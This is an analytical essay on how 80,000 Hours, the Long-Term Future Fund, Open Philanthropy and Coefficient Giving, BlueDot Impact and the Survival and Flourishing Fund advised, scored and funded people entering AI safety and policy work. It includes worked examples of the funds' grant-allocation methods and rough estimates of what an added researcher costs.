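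In the same version, 80,000 Hours used a very simple model to estimate that someone who works for the government in Washington can expect to spend 6 per cent of their career in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career officials. That is an average of 2.4 years over a 40-year career, though most people would spend no time there. 80,000 Hours guessed that its readers would do better than average. It also noted that an influential government job leaves people with many options afterwards, which makes failing less damaging.

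None of these figures measures the chance that an official will be in the right office when an important decision about AI comes up, or will know what to recommend. The 2023 revision was a little more cautious than the 2019 original, changing "a chance" that the path would lead to little social impact to "a significant chance".

80,000 Hours warned in its 2019 summary that some of the best long-term positions would be closed to non-Americans. When a reader asked about the European Union, the reply was that policy work there was probably valuable too, although few of the top AI companies were based there, and that British citizens might do better to focus on British policy. Even so, 80,000 Hours thought that many people in effective altruism overestimated how competitive its priority paths were, and that a significant fraction of graduates could get some of the best government jobs.

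### Jack Clark and the view from a company

Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, criticised the article in early 2019. 80,000 Hours interviewed him and two OpenAI colleagues, Brundage and Amanda Askell, for the podcast episode *Whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*. They compared working at OpenAI with working in the US government. Bowerman and Hutchinson then joined the host, Robert Wiblin, to respond to Clark's critique and discuss how valuable government roles are.

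Clark's own job involved influencing officials from outside government. Technology companies traditionally send a lobbyist or former politician to talk to government, while the people who understand the technology stay at head office. Clark thought this left both sides poorly informed. Clark spent perhaps half the working week explaining to policymakers where AI might go over the next four or five years, and found that they rarely heard this from anyone technical. Clark also urged people interested in AI policy to write newsletters, because congressional staffers kept saying they needed more to read.

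If outsiders can teach officials what they need to know, having an expert inside government adds less than Bowerman's third premise suggests. But the officials who spoke to 80,000 Hours thought they had most often done good by stopping bad drafts inside their agencies, which an outsider usually can't do. The newsletter also helps only if someone in government reads it and acts on it.

In the same episode, Brundage called the distinction between short-term and long-term AI policy "super overblown" and admitted helping to spread it in the 2017 guide. Brundage now thought that both kinds of work might involve the same companies, government offices and even policies. This makes the government path look less speculative, because an official working on current AI issues might already be helping with later ones.

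### An in-house policy specialist

In 2017, 80,000 Hours hired Bowerman, previously assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, as a full-time specialist on AI policy careers. The job was also an experiment, because 80,000 Hours suspected that experienced people needed an adviser who knew their field.

In 2018, Bowerman surveyed 134 people in the effective altruism community about what kept them out of AI policy. The main obstacle was not knowing what specific options they had, followed by a lack of credentials and money. The 2019 article was partly a response to this. If the survey was right, many of these people already accepted that AI policy was important and needed to know which jobs to apply for, so requiring them to explain their path to impact would have helped them little.

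Bowerman advised 46 people that year. 80,000 Hours had hoped for more, but each attempt to write publicly about AI policy led to disputes over how to present it, and Bowerman shifted towards research and writing. Staff considered a scholarship for AI policy but decided against it. They planned to focus on advising in 2019 so they could compare the specialist service with ordinary advising.

### How 80,000 Hours scored a career change

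80,000 Hours counted a "significant plan change" when someone reported changing their career plans because of its work and expected to do more good as a result. Small changes counted as much as large ones. According to 80,000 Hours (2016), it began rating the changes in October 2015 to make it harder to grow by adding lots of small ones.

The rating depended on how likely the change was to have happened anyway and on how much it increased the person's expected impact. A change rated 10 earned ten points, a change rated 100 earned a hundred, and so on. By the end of 2018 the scale looked like this:

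| Rating | Typical example | Recorded in 2018 | Total since 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pledging to give part of one's income to charity | 487 | 1,986 |
| 10 | Taking an entry-level policy job, or starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety | 38 | 133 |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute or OpenAI | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | As for 100, but with about ten times the impact | 0 | 1 |

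80,000 Hours also translated the ratings into "donor dollars", roughly the size of the donation to the Long-Term Future Fund that would do as much good. It valued an average change rated 1 at about $7,000 and one rated 100 at more than $1 million. For the largest changes, it usually asked donors or researchers in the relevant field for their own estimates.

More of the early changes were into technical AI safety than into policy. At the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours credited itself with more than 15 people in graduate school who were aiming to do technical safety research. It described five people in AI policy and strategy. Two already worked in government and planned to focus more on AI safety, and three were at universities.

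80,000 Hours' 2018 review and notes give seven people as examples. Three of them, including O'Keefe, had moved into AI policy or governance, and one into technical safety. The three in policy or governance worked at research institutes or a think tank, not in government, though O'Keefe also planned to join OpenAI. Because these examples were chosen, they can't be used to estimate a proportion, but they suggest that "AI policy" in these years often meant research about government.

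### What the points rewarded

The scale encouraged advisers to look for a few very large successes, as hits-based giving encourages funders to do. Suppose an adviser can spend a week either helping ten people make changes rated 1 or helping one person who has a 15 per cent chance of making a change rated 100. The first option scores 10 points, and the second averages 15, though it usually scores nothing.

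80,000 Hours stopped giving workshops in 2017 and moved staff to one-to-one calls, because calls produced more points per hour and many more changes rated 10. The next year it focused on building what it called a "machine" for changes rated 100. It knew that promoting such competitive jobs was demoralising some readers and said it deeply regretted any harm, but it still expected to do more good by serving the narrower audience.

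The ratings also depended on 80,000 Hours' own list of careers. A typical change rated 100 was a move into a promising position in one of its priority paths, so an adviser could score highly by persuading someone to follow the list, even if the list was wrong. Asking people in the same field to estimate the value of a new colleague was only a partial check, since they had presumably chosen the field because they thought it important.

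The points system gave advisers less incentive to promote government careers than the 2019 article might suggest. An entry-level policy job was worth 10 points and a research post at OpenAI 100, but Bowerman's argument depended on people starting in junior jobs and rising over many years. 80,000 Hours raised ratings as careers progressed, but an adviser who wanted points soon would have done better to fill a research post. In 2018, Bowerman's advising earned 0.3 points an hour, the same as general advising. Under revised weights, Bowerman's earned 0.7 and general advising 0.4. Both samples were small, and 80,000 Hours thought it was too early to tell which service was better.

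Counterfactual credit caused another difficulty, which 80,000 Hours explained with an imaginary career changer called Sally. One group spends 49 hours helping Sally and a second group spends one hour. If Sally needed both groups' help to change career, each group can claim full credit for the change. If either group's help alone would have been enough, neither gets any credit. 80,000 Hours knew this was unsatisfactory but had not found a better method.

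80,000 Hours had some safeguards for its ratings. Staff lowered a rating when someone failed to follow through, gave less credit for promises than for results, and in 2018 began to record cases where they had made someone's career worse. They found only five and assumed they had missed others. The estimates could still change a great deal. In 2017, 80,000 Hours valued all its plan changes to date at $55.8 million, and one person accounted for $20 million of that. It thought it would have valued that person's change at about $3 million a year earlier.

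Around 2023, Hoskin wrote in *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team* that advisers were more likely to point people towards causes like AI safety than away from them, but that she usually wouldn't push someone who felt good about their current work to switch. She had no good statistics comparing what people were interested in when they applied, what they discussed on the call and what they ended up doing, so it is hard to tell how often advisers changed someone's direction and how often the person was already heading that way.

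## 2018–2024: Grants to independent researchers and for retraining

People could follow 80,000 Hours' advice only if they could afford to, and Bowerman's 2018 survey had found that lack of money was one of the main things keeping people out of AI policy. From late 2018 the Long-Term Future Fund paid many individuals to retrain or do independent research, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy launched a programme that paid for graduate study. The two funders also drew on 80,000 Hours' audience. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund tripled in November 2020, which its managers attributed largely to better outreach, particularly through 80,000 Hours' job board and newsletter.

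### How the fund reviewed an application

The Long-Term Future Fund gave mostly to established organisations in its first two rounds, under Nick Beckstead, and published little about its reasons. A new team took over in 2018. It included Oliver Habryka and Helen Toner, who had earlier managed Open Philanthropy's grantmaking process. The new managers made more grants, many of them speculative and many to individuals, and explained their reasons at length.

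The Long-Term Future Fund's report *April 2019* (2019) describes an improvised process. Applications were open for about a month, and then an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led the managers to reopen them for two more weeks. The managers voted independently, discussed the results, and recommended 23 grants. The manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the public explanation. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund, had to approve each grant. It considered a project on preventing burnout to be outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor paid for it instead.

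By 2023 the procedure was more formal. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, one manager, the "principal investigator", assessed an application's benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold had previously varied between 2.0 and 2.5, and was 2.9 in 2023.

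If three managers score an application 5, 2 and 1, the average is 2.67, which passes a threshold of 2.5 but fails one of 2.9. Averaging can lead managers to reject a project that one of them loves and the others find merely acceptable, which is the kind of compromise Karnofsky had warned about. This probably happened less often than one would expect from the rule, because by 2023 most applications had only one evaluator, with the chair, Asya Bergal, giving a second opinion. The score also combined everything in one number, so nobody could tell from it how much a manager had cared about the path to impact.

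Managers worked part-time, generally three to ten hours a week. They had other jobs in the field, and the fund considered this an advantage. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund in its last years, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views of their own, which makes it hard for them to back promising ideas that others overlook.

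After becoming chair in 2021, Bergal replaced the fund's three application rounds a year with rolling applications and stopped requiring a public report on every grant. Detailed write-ups became rare, and between January 2022 and April 2023, 11 per cent of the money went to grants that the fund did not report publicly at all. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal described this as a trade between two theories of change for the fund, which could either improve the community's thinking by publishing its reasons or make more good grants. Bergal preferred more grants but thought there was room for disagreement.

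### Three grants and who wrote the path

The earlier write-ups often quote the application and then give the manager's own reasons. In 2019 the fund gave Orpheus Lummis $10,000 to study AI techniques and safety before starting a doctorate in machine learning. The published excerpt from the application lists tasks, including working through textbooks, joining a reading group in Montreal and starting a public index of AI safety papers. Lummis doesn't explain in the excerpt how these tasks would reduce a risk, but may have done so elsewhere in the application.

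Habryka supplied the missing steps. He thought a student on a conventional academic path could easily end up making AI more capable, which he considered generally harmful even when the student cared about safety. Paying for time to study might prevent that, and Lummis might also help build a safety community in Montreal. Habryka was less confident in this grant than in any other he recommended that round, and he had not checked Lummis's references in detail. He accepted the uncertainty because the grant was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do much harm.

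Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student who supported himself by teaching, did offer a path to impact. He had designed a way to measure how much an AI system changes its surroundings, so that designers could limit those changes, and wanted time to study several related problems. He argued that understanding such problems clearly would make good outcomes from AI more likely. Habryka thought this research was very unlikely to produce much progress on what he considered the core problems, but still recommended $30,000. He admired how Turner worked, reading textbooks, asking for criticism early and writing up ideas clearly, and hoped others would do the same. Researchers Habryka trusted were also excited about the work, and he would probably not have recommended the grant without their endorsement.

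The fund went on to support Turner repeatedly. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list another $220,000 for a year's research in their report on grants from January 2022 to April 2023. Habryka still disagreed with Turner's choice of direction, but thought these were probably among the best grants the fund had made in recent years. He had expected Turner's approach to be fruitless, but Turner had found more of interest in it than Habryka had thought possible. Habryka was judging his own decisions as a fund manager, though he was unusual in admitting that he had been at least partly wrong.

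Richard Ngo mostly supplied the path to impact for his own grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's report *November 2020* (2020) describes a grant of up to $150,000 for a doctorate at Cambridge on the analogy between how human intelligence developed and how artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) might develop. Ngo argued that most beliefs about future AI rest on loose analogies with humans, and that clarifying them would benefit other safety research. Bergal quoted this and wrote, "I agree with Richard's justification for this work." Bergal added the counterfactual. Ngo had missed the deadline for university funding and would otherwise have had to wait a year, and his previous job, at the AI company DeepMind, had been mainly engineering.

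A manager could therefore write the path to impact, reject the applicant's path and fund the person anyway, or accept the applicant's version. The fund published only its successful applications, and these three are too few to show which was most common. But Turner's case suggests that applicants did not have to convince the fund's managers of their theory of how AI risk would fall. He needed to convince them that he was a good researcher and to have other people vouch for the research.

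### More applications than the managers could study

Bergal published figures for two periods, before and after the move to rolling applications. The percentages and averages below follow from them.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Share funded | 16% | 30% |
| Total | About $1.3 million | About $9.1 million |
| Average grant | About $38,000 | About $35,000 |

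The number of applications quadrupled, and the share that succeeded nearly doubled. The fund may have had more money for each good application, better people may have been applying, or managers may have become more lenient; the totals don't show which. The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, when money for the field became scarcer. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants made earlier that year.

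For the slightly longer period from January 2022 to April 2023, the fund reported accepting 37.4 per cent of applications, or 50 per cent excluding "desk rejections", which it made without a full evaluation. These percentages imply that it rejected about a quarter of applications this way.

The fund's managers had little time for each application. In mid-2023 there were nine of them, counting temporary ones. If each had worked the five hours a week the fund asked for all year, which was more than many did, they would have had about 2.7 hours for each of the 878 applications, including reading, calling references, discussion and correspondence. Half of applicants heard back within 29 days, but the average wait was 54 days because a few waited far longer.

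Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, explained in a comment on Bergal's essay how the shortage of time affected decisions. New organisations with substantial budgets and "novel theories of change" took particularly long to evaluate, so the fund was more likely to support individuals. Managers also relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions of an applicant. The fund therefore easily found people to support from effective altruism and the related rationalist community, but was much less likely to notice promising people whom nobody on the team knew.

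This is one former manager's account, and Kagan gave no figures, but the write-ups fit it. Habryka recommended $100,000 for the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy in 2020 without fully understanding her research agenda, relying on strong references from two research institutes and some independent researchers. When he recommended Tegan McCaslin for independent research on AI strategy in 2019, he argued that helping someone who had already shown skill and earned trust took fewer resources than finding someone new, because an equally able outsider would need a few years to reach that point. In a public Q&A held by the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) in December, Habryka also said that the team lacked the capacity to check whether a new organisation deserved even $500,000 a year.

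Knowing an applicant can be a legitimate reason to fund them, since a former colleague may know things about the applicant's judgment that don't appear on a form. But this puts unfamiliar people with unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage, because the reviewer can't rely on references and must also spend hours the fund doesn't have working out whether the path to impact makes sense. A better written answer about impact might help such applicants a little, but somebody would still have to check it.

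Kagan proposed hiring managers with more time and less expertise. Bergal doubted this would work, because weaker evaluators had sometimes missed an important point or rejected an application that Bergal thought very good. Bergal couldn't trust their summaries and ended up reading the full applications as well, which made Bergal even more of a bottleneck.

### Open Philanthropy's career grants

Open Philanthropy's programme began in 2020 as early-career funding, mainly for graduate study. According to *Updates to Open Phil's career development and transition*, Open Philanthropy later renamed the programme career development and transition funding and explicitly included people later in their careers. It also made clear that the programme would continue to pay for independent study, unpaid internships and time spent exploring a new career.

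Applicants to this programme have to state a path to impact. According to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, they should describe how the study or internship would help them enter a career in which they could plausibly make a substantial contribution. They should also explain how entering that career could reduce a global catastrophic risk or otherwise improve the long-term future. Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding* had the same wording before the funder changed its name. The requirement covers the step between having a job and helping with the problem, which 80,000 Hours' application left out.

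The proposal and the accompanying personal statement are each limited to 250 words. Reviewers accept that a plan may be unlikely to work out, and look for evidence that the applicant has thought about it critically and in reasonable detail. Karnofsky similarly wanted to find out in conversation whether someone understands the weak points of their own idea. But from 250 words, a reviewer may learn as much about how well the applicant writes, or how familiar they are with the field's usual arguments, as about how carefully they have thought about the plan.

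The programme also considers counterfactual impact, and may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support from elsewhere. It gives nine examples of people it would fund. Only one, a student going to law or public policy school, has the stated aim of working on policy in government. Most of the others are heading for technical work or biosecurity, or are still exploring.

The sums grew quickly but remained a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending on field-building. *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* (2021) records awards of about $1.77 million over two years, and its 2022 successor of the same title records about $4.83 million. For comparison, Open Philanthropy (2022) put the whole team's commitments in 2021 at about $60 million. *Support for career development and transitions* lists $6.76 million for individuals from 2022 to 2024. Open Philanthropy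 also gave $753,162 to help people change careers after the FTX Future Fund, which had been supporting them, collapsed.

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot Impact for several weeks, while keeping the final decision. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs AI safety courses, had started its own grants for people changing careers. By then, an applicant to either organisation would have had to explain how their work might reduce catastrophic risk, because BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* tells people to prepare a theory of change before they apply.

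### What became of the grantees

The most systematic early check on the Long-Term Future Fund was an outside review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). It covered grantees from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, who had had about two years or more to produce something. Sempere briefly searched Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, and made only a few direct enquiries. Sempere then compared the results with what the fund seemed to have expected.

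| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected, and they account for about 41 per cent of the money. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40 per cent, which is lower than the table shows. The six grants with unknown outcomes could change the rate by more than this difference, from 48 per cent if they all failed to 74 per cent if they all succeeded. Sempere at first took finding nothing online as a sign of failure, but after following up some grants found that several people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

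There were also conflicts of interest, and Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000 because of them. The fund had given Sempere $41,337 for research in November 2020, outside the rounds under review. Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the study, had received $70,000 in April 2019 and was one of the fund's temporary managers in 2021. These ties don't show that the ratings are wrong, but few people without ties to the fund knew enough to do the work.

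The categories measure success against expectations, so a grant could score well by meeting a modest goal. They also don't measure any effect on risk. Sempere rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, as more successful than expected because his average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. It was still unknown whether those viewers became researchers or donors, or changed anything else. The study covered workshops, videos and community projects as well as research and retraining, so its success rate can't be taken as the rate for upskilling grants.

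Sempere noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better. A fund that acted on this would favour applicants with results over those with only a plan. But applicants would then have to produce their first results without a grant, which is easier for people with savings or an undemanding job.

Coefficient Giving publishes accounts of four people who received its career grants. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft, took a master's degree, and now tests AI models at the British government's AI Security Institute. Robi Rahman moved from chemical engineering through data science to research on technical governance. Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, went into AI governance research. Bryce Cai planned to try several kinds of technical safety research but took an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which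 then hired him. He now works on tests of what AI systems can do in biology.

All four are successes that the funder chose to publish, so they tell us more about what a grant changes than about how often grants work. Cai estimated that the grant sped up his move into AI safety by several months, which is a real benefit but a much smaller one than if he would never have entered the field without it.

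### The cost of one more researcher

Suppose that a fund makes 100 upskilling grants of $40,000 each, slightly more than the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant. A quarter of the grantees find a post in AI safety, and half of those would have found one anyway. The fund has spent $4 million, and 25 people have posts, but only 12.5 of them owe their posts to the grants. The cost per additional researcher is

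$40,000 / (0.25 × 0.5) = $320,000

which is eight times the cost of a grant. The two probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If half the grantees find posts and only a quarter of those would have done so anyway, the cost is about $107,000. If a tenth find posts and four-fifths of those would have done so anyway, it is $2 million.

Cai's account suggests a third possibility, that everyone who found a post would have found one eventually and the grant only saved time. Adam Gleave, an AI researcher and one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, wrote in its May 2021 report that for doctoral students, the fund's grants had most often let them start their doctorates earlier without changing their long-term direction. If the 100 grants bring 25 people into the field six months early, the same $4 million buys 12.5 extra years of work, at $320,000 a year. That is the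 same figure as before, but it now pays for one extra year of work rather than for adding someone who might stay in the field for decades.

Gleave also estimated roughly what such work was worth. He would be very excited to buy an extra hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time for $50, would weakly favour it at $100, and would lean against it at $200. At 2,000 working hours a year, $320,000 a year is $160 an hour, between the price he weakly favoured and the one he leaned against. An additional researcher who costs $320,000 in total and stays for five years works out at $32 an hour, below the price that would make him very excited. Gleave said his figures could easily be four times higher or lower for a particular person. The comparison is also rough because it leaves out the salary that an employer pays later and any useful work the grantee does during the grant.

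The number of available jobs may matter more than any of this. In the 2020 session, one participant said that every entry-level job in AI safety was very competitive, and Bergal agreed. If an employer has one vacancy and two good applicants, a grant that helps one of them get the job adds nobody to the field. The employer may get a somewhat better researcher, and the grant's value is then the difference between what the two would have contributed in that job. Funders can ask on an application form what the grant would change for the applicant, but the applicant is unlikely to know whom they would displace. Grants do add researchers when employers have vacancies they can't fill, or when people can do good work without an employer.

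Gleave identified adverse selection as another difficulty with funding doctorates. Governments, universities and supervisors all pay for doctoral students, so a small fund tends to get applications from people they have turned down. He made an exception in 2021 for Amon Elders, who received $250,000. Elders was ineligible for most other funding in the United Kingdom because he was a non-British student after Brexit, and he had five offers, including from Oxford and Cambridge.

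### The dispute over independent research

The fund's managers disagreed about whether people should do AI safety research on their own for long. Gleave thought it was hard to be productive in isolation and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. He still recommended $60,000 for Adam Shimi in 2021 because Shimi had a doctorate in computer science and was getting about an hour of informal mentoring a week from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI. Another reason was that Shimi wanted a job at an organisation, which the pandemic had made harder to find.

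A participant in the 2020 session replied that the founders of the first AI safety organisations had no mentors in the subject either, and that independent researchers now had more support than those founders did. However, this comparison leaves out people who worked alone, got nowhere and didn't start organisations. Gleave said he would be more enthusiastic if flourishing communities of independent researchers formed. Online forums helped, but he still thought an organisation was much better, especially for anyone who might later want a traditional career.

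Supporters of independent research also value variety. Some managers worried about the incentives in established institutions, particularly universities, where researchers may choose topics that are easy to publish. Turner's grants changed a sceptic's mind, which is some evidence that unfashionable work can be worth funding, though Turner was a doctoral student when the grants began. But if a handful of managers award grants based on references from people they trust, independent researchers may also have good reason to choose problems that those people like.

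Grantees can also start sooner, because they don't have to wait for an organisation to create a vacancy. Gleave replied that if organisations were growing too slowly, he would rather help them grow faster. The fund could also be slow. By 2023 it was telling applicants with urgent requests that it might not reply in time and that they should apply elsewhere as well.

Most grants to individuals were for a career change or a single project, and the managers didn't expect to renew them. One questioner feared that people would run out of money and go back to more secure work. Habryka had made a similar point about McCaslin in 2019, arguing that a researcher with no savings has to focus on earning money soon and can't take the time to learn or to find the right place. He wanted McCaslin to have a comfortable reserve. A grant of six months or a year provides that reserve, but the grantee may spend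 part of the time applying for the next grant.

Gleave defended higher standards for renewals as a natural part of hits-based giving, since a fund that backs many people who may fail has to be willing to stop funding those who clearly have failed. He also thought that a short grant could help employers who would hesitate to hire a promising but risky candidate, because they could look at what the person had done with the money. The fund renewed some grants, including those of Miles, Kosoy and Turner.

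A harder objection to answer is that independent researchers get too little feedback. Nobody supervises them day to day, and Habryka wrote in 2019 that funders in effective altruism tended to give their grantees little feedback. In 2023 he explained that he usually set a grantee's pay about 30 per cent below industry pay. He wanted it high enough to keep talented people from leaving for companies, but low enough not to attract people who applied because they expected little supervision. The fund did arrange for researchers at MIRI to assess the work of three people it supported in 2019. BlueDot goes further and requires brief weekly updates, regular conversations and a final report. These checks make it easier to notice a failing plan, but take away some of the freedom that made independent work attractive.

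Gleave's position seems the most reasonable on this evidence. A grant of about a year has a fair chance of helping someone who already has research experience, a mentor and a realistic prospect of a job. The case for funding beginners to work alone for years is much weaker. Sempere's findings also support this view, although they come from only 23 grants.

### Where the funding stands in 2026

When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, Parikh's reasons included that other funders now made many grants for career changes and technical research, and that the managers thought their other work was more valuable. He also mentioned friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism. He said grants to individuals were legally more complicated than grants to charities, and that he had found himself avoiding unusual projects because of the trouble they would cause. About $3.7 million remained,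 and roughly $0.9 million of it was to go to the new Transformative AI Fund.

Some of the managers continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, an offshoot that makes grants only for reducing risks from AI. It uses the same scale from −5 to +5 and expects to set its threshold between 2.5 and 3. The fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists "theory of change" first among its criteria, meaning a concrete idea of how the work could reduce AI risk. It adds that the managers will still fund a project with a vaguer case if they think it is good enough. Managers can therefore set the criterion aside, as Habryka did with Turner.

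BlueDot Impact has become a major source of small grants. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 directory of the field's funders, says BlueDot began making grants in 2026. BlueDot's *Grants* lists $4.3 million across 1,359 "rapid grants", an average of about $3,200, and $5.3 million across 84 career transition grants, an average of about $63,000. The larger grants require full-time work and generally don't pay for a master's degree or doctorate, which BlueDot thinks is seldom the most direct route into the field. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, still pays for graduate study.

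The Transformative AI Fund takes applications at any time and will make small grants to individuals, but it mainly wants to fund new organisations. In the launch announcement, EA Funds argued that the field already had plenty of courses, fellowships and upskilling grants to develop people, but too few organisations able to hire them. If that is right, some people who retrained with grants have been competing for the same few jobs. The new fund has full-time staff, expects most grants to be below $150,000, and plans to publish its reasons for some of them every quarter.

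## 2019–2026: The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets each recommender back its own choices

The Survival and Flourishing Fund appoints a group of evaluators, called recommenders, and lets each of them direct part of a donor's money, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund averaged its managers' scores. When it announced its grants for the second half of 2023, the fund explained that its system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, whether or not the others agree (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

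### How the S-process works

The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Andrew Critch, a mathematician who established the fund with Jaan Tallinn's support, helped to develop it. The steps are:

1. Each recommender gives each applicant a marginal value function, which states how much good the next dollar would do given what the applicant already has.
2. Software simulates an allocation. The recommenders take turns, and each turn sends a small sum to the applicant that the recommender currently values most.
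3. The recommenders vote on what to discuss, argue about it, and revise their functions. Their numbers become final at the end of the last meeting.
4. The donor gives each recommender a function too, stating how valuable it is to let that person direct the next dollar. The donor can also revise these.
5. The donor makes any final adjustments and decides the grants.

The software can recalculate whenever somebody changes a function, so the steps overlap in practice.

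Here is an invented example with two recommenders, A and B, and two applicants, X and Y. The donor has $300,000 and the software hands it out in steps of $50,000. (In 2021 the real steps were $1,000.)

| | First $50,000 | Second $50,000 | Third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's value for X | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| A's value for Y | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B's value for X | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B's value for Y | 9 | 6 | 3 |
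| Donor's value for deferring to A | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Donor's value for deferring to B | 9 | 7 | 5 |

At each step, the donor defers to the recommender with the higher current value, who then picks an applicant.

| Step | Donor defers to | Recommender picks | X's total | Y's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (10) | X (10) | $50,000 | $0 |
| 2 | B (9) | Y (9) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 3 | A (8) | X (8) | $100,000 | $50,000 |
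| 4 | B (7) | Y (6) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 | A (6) | X (6) | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| 6 | B (5) | Y (3) | $150,000 | $150,000 |

X and Y each get $150,000. A rule requiring a first value of at least 5 from both recommenders would have rejected X, because B gave it 2. The S-process funds X without anyone deciding whether A or B is right about it.

The software never compares A's numbers with B's. If B multiplied every value by 100, the result would be the same, because B's numbers only determine how B's share is spent. But X's funding still depends on the donor trusting A. If the donor had only $150,000 and valued deferring to B at 13, 12 and 11, B would direct all of it to Y, and X would get nothing, however highly A valued it.

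### When one backer is enough

Unusual projects can be much more likely to get funded if they need only one backer. Suppose six recommenders judge independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being excited about a strange project that would succeed. There is a 74 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁶) that at least one is excited, but less than a 2 per cent chance that a majority of four or more are.

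Letting each recommender act alone also helps bad projects. If each of six recommenders has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, the project has a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one backer, but less than a one in 10,000 chance of winning four votes. Philosophers use the term "unilateralist's curse" for this problem, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone because any member can act alone.

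Both calculations assume that the recommenders think independently. If all six always agreed, the successful project would have a 20 per cent chance under either rule, and the S-process would gain nothing by requiring only one backer. The choice of recommenders therefore matters as much as the software. In 2021, Tallinn picked candidates with varied perspectives, mixed new people with returning ones, and made part of the final selection at random.

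### What happens to the path to impact

The Survival and Flourishing Fund still asks for a path to impact. Its form includes a question about an organisation's plan for humanity's survival and flourishing, and some applicants later objected to that question. Under the fund's 2026 rules, a university or large organisation that submits several applications must also give each one its own team, budget and "plan for impact".

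The fund does not require recommenders to agree about an applicant's answer. One may find the plan convincing, another may ignore it and back the people, and a third may have a reason for funding the work that the applicant never thought of. All three enter the same kind of function, which records how much good they expect the money to do but not why. Tallinn publishes his priorities as guidance, and recommenders can fund work outside them.

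According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, recommenders must at least skim every application that passes the fund's first screen, but they don't have to evaluate each one fully, so most may not study an applicant's plan at all. An applicant whose plan takes an hour to understand therefore needs a recommender who is willing to give it that much time.

The S-process is an alternative to having a committee judge a project's path to impact, though each recommender can still demand one. It also gives outsiders less to examine than the Long-Term Future Fund's early write-ups, which showed when a manager had rejected an applicant's reasoning but funded the work anyway. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes grant amounts and lists the purpose of nearly every grant as "general support".

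### What one recommender thought the process rewarded

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who is not an effective altruist, was one of the six recommenders in the second round of 2021, which allocated $9.6 million. In a long account published afterwards, he praised the other recommenders and said he thought everyone had tried to report their views honestly. He also listed ten things an applicant should do to get more money, but stressed that these were not what he wanted applicants to do.

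One was to have an impact story that evaluators could easily recognise. A group that promised to write AI policy papers explaining that unsafe actions are cheaper than safe ones would get a reaction like "that's something that does something, I guess". Vague claims about gaining influence had a similar effect. If Mowshowitz is right, recommenders often checked whether a path to impact looked familiar instead of testing its steps.

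Another was to ask for a lot of money. Recommenders set three numbers for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would stop being useful, and how sharply the value curved in between. By default it fell in a straight line. If the first dollar is worth v and money stops being useful at D dollars, the next dollar after x dollars is worth

v × (1 − x/D)

Recommenders also gave a value to "hold", an imaginary applicant that stood for keeping the money for a later round. If holding a dollar is worth half as much as giving an applicant its first dollar, the recommender stops at D/2. A group that could use $200,000 then gets $100,000, and to get the full $200,000 it has to persuade the recommender that it could use $400,000. Recommenders could bend the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they had not corrected nearly enough. The fund was already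 planning to let them enter any declining curve.

Mowshowitz also advised applicants to show basic competence, know insiders without creating a conflict of interest, and avoid anything that might make evaluators uncomfortable. This is odd advice for a process built around enthusiasm, but he explained that the round had more money than obvious places to put it. Any one recommender, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part. An applicant could therefore get a grant without exciting anyone, by persuading one recommender that it was better than nothing and giving nobody a reason to worry.

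He thought this discouraged ambitious projects that would probably fail, because applicants with small, concrete achievements looked more competent than those who had attempted long shots. Karnofsky wanted hits-based giving to do the opposite. Even when one person can approve a grant, they may not use that power to take risks.

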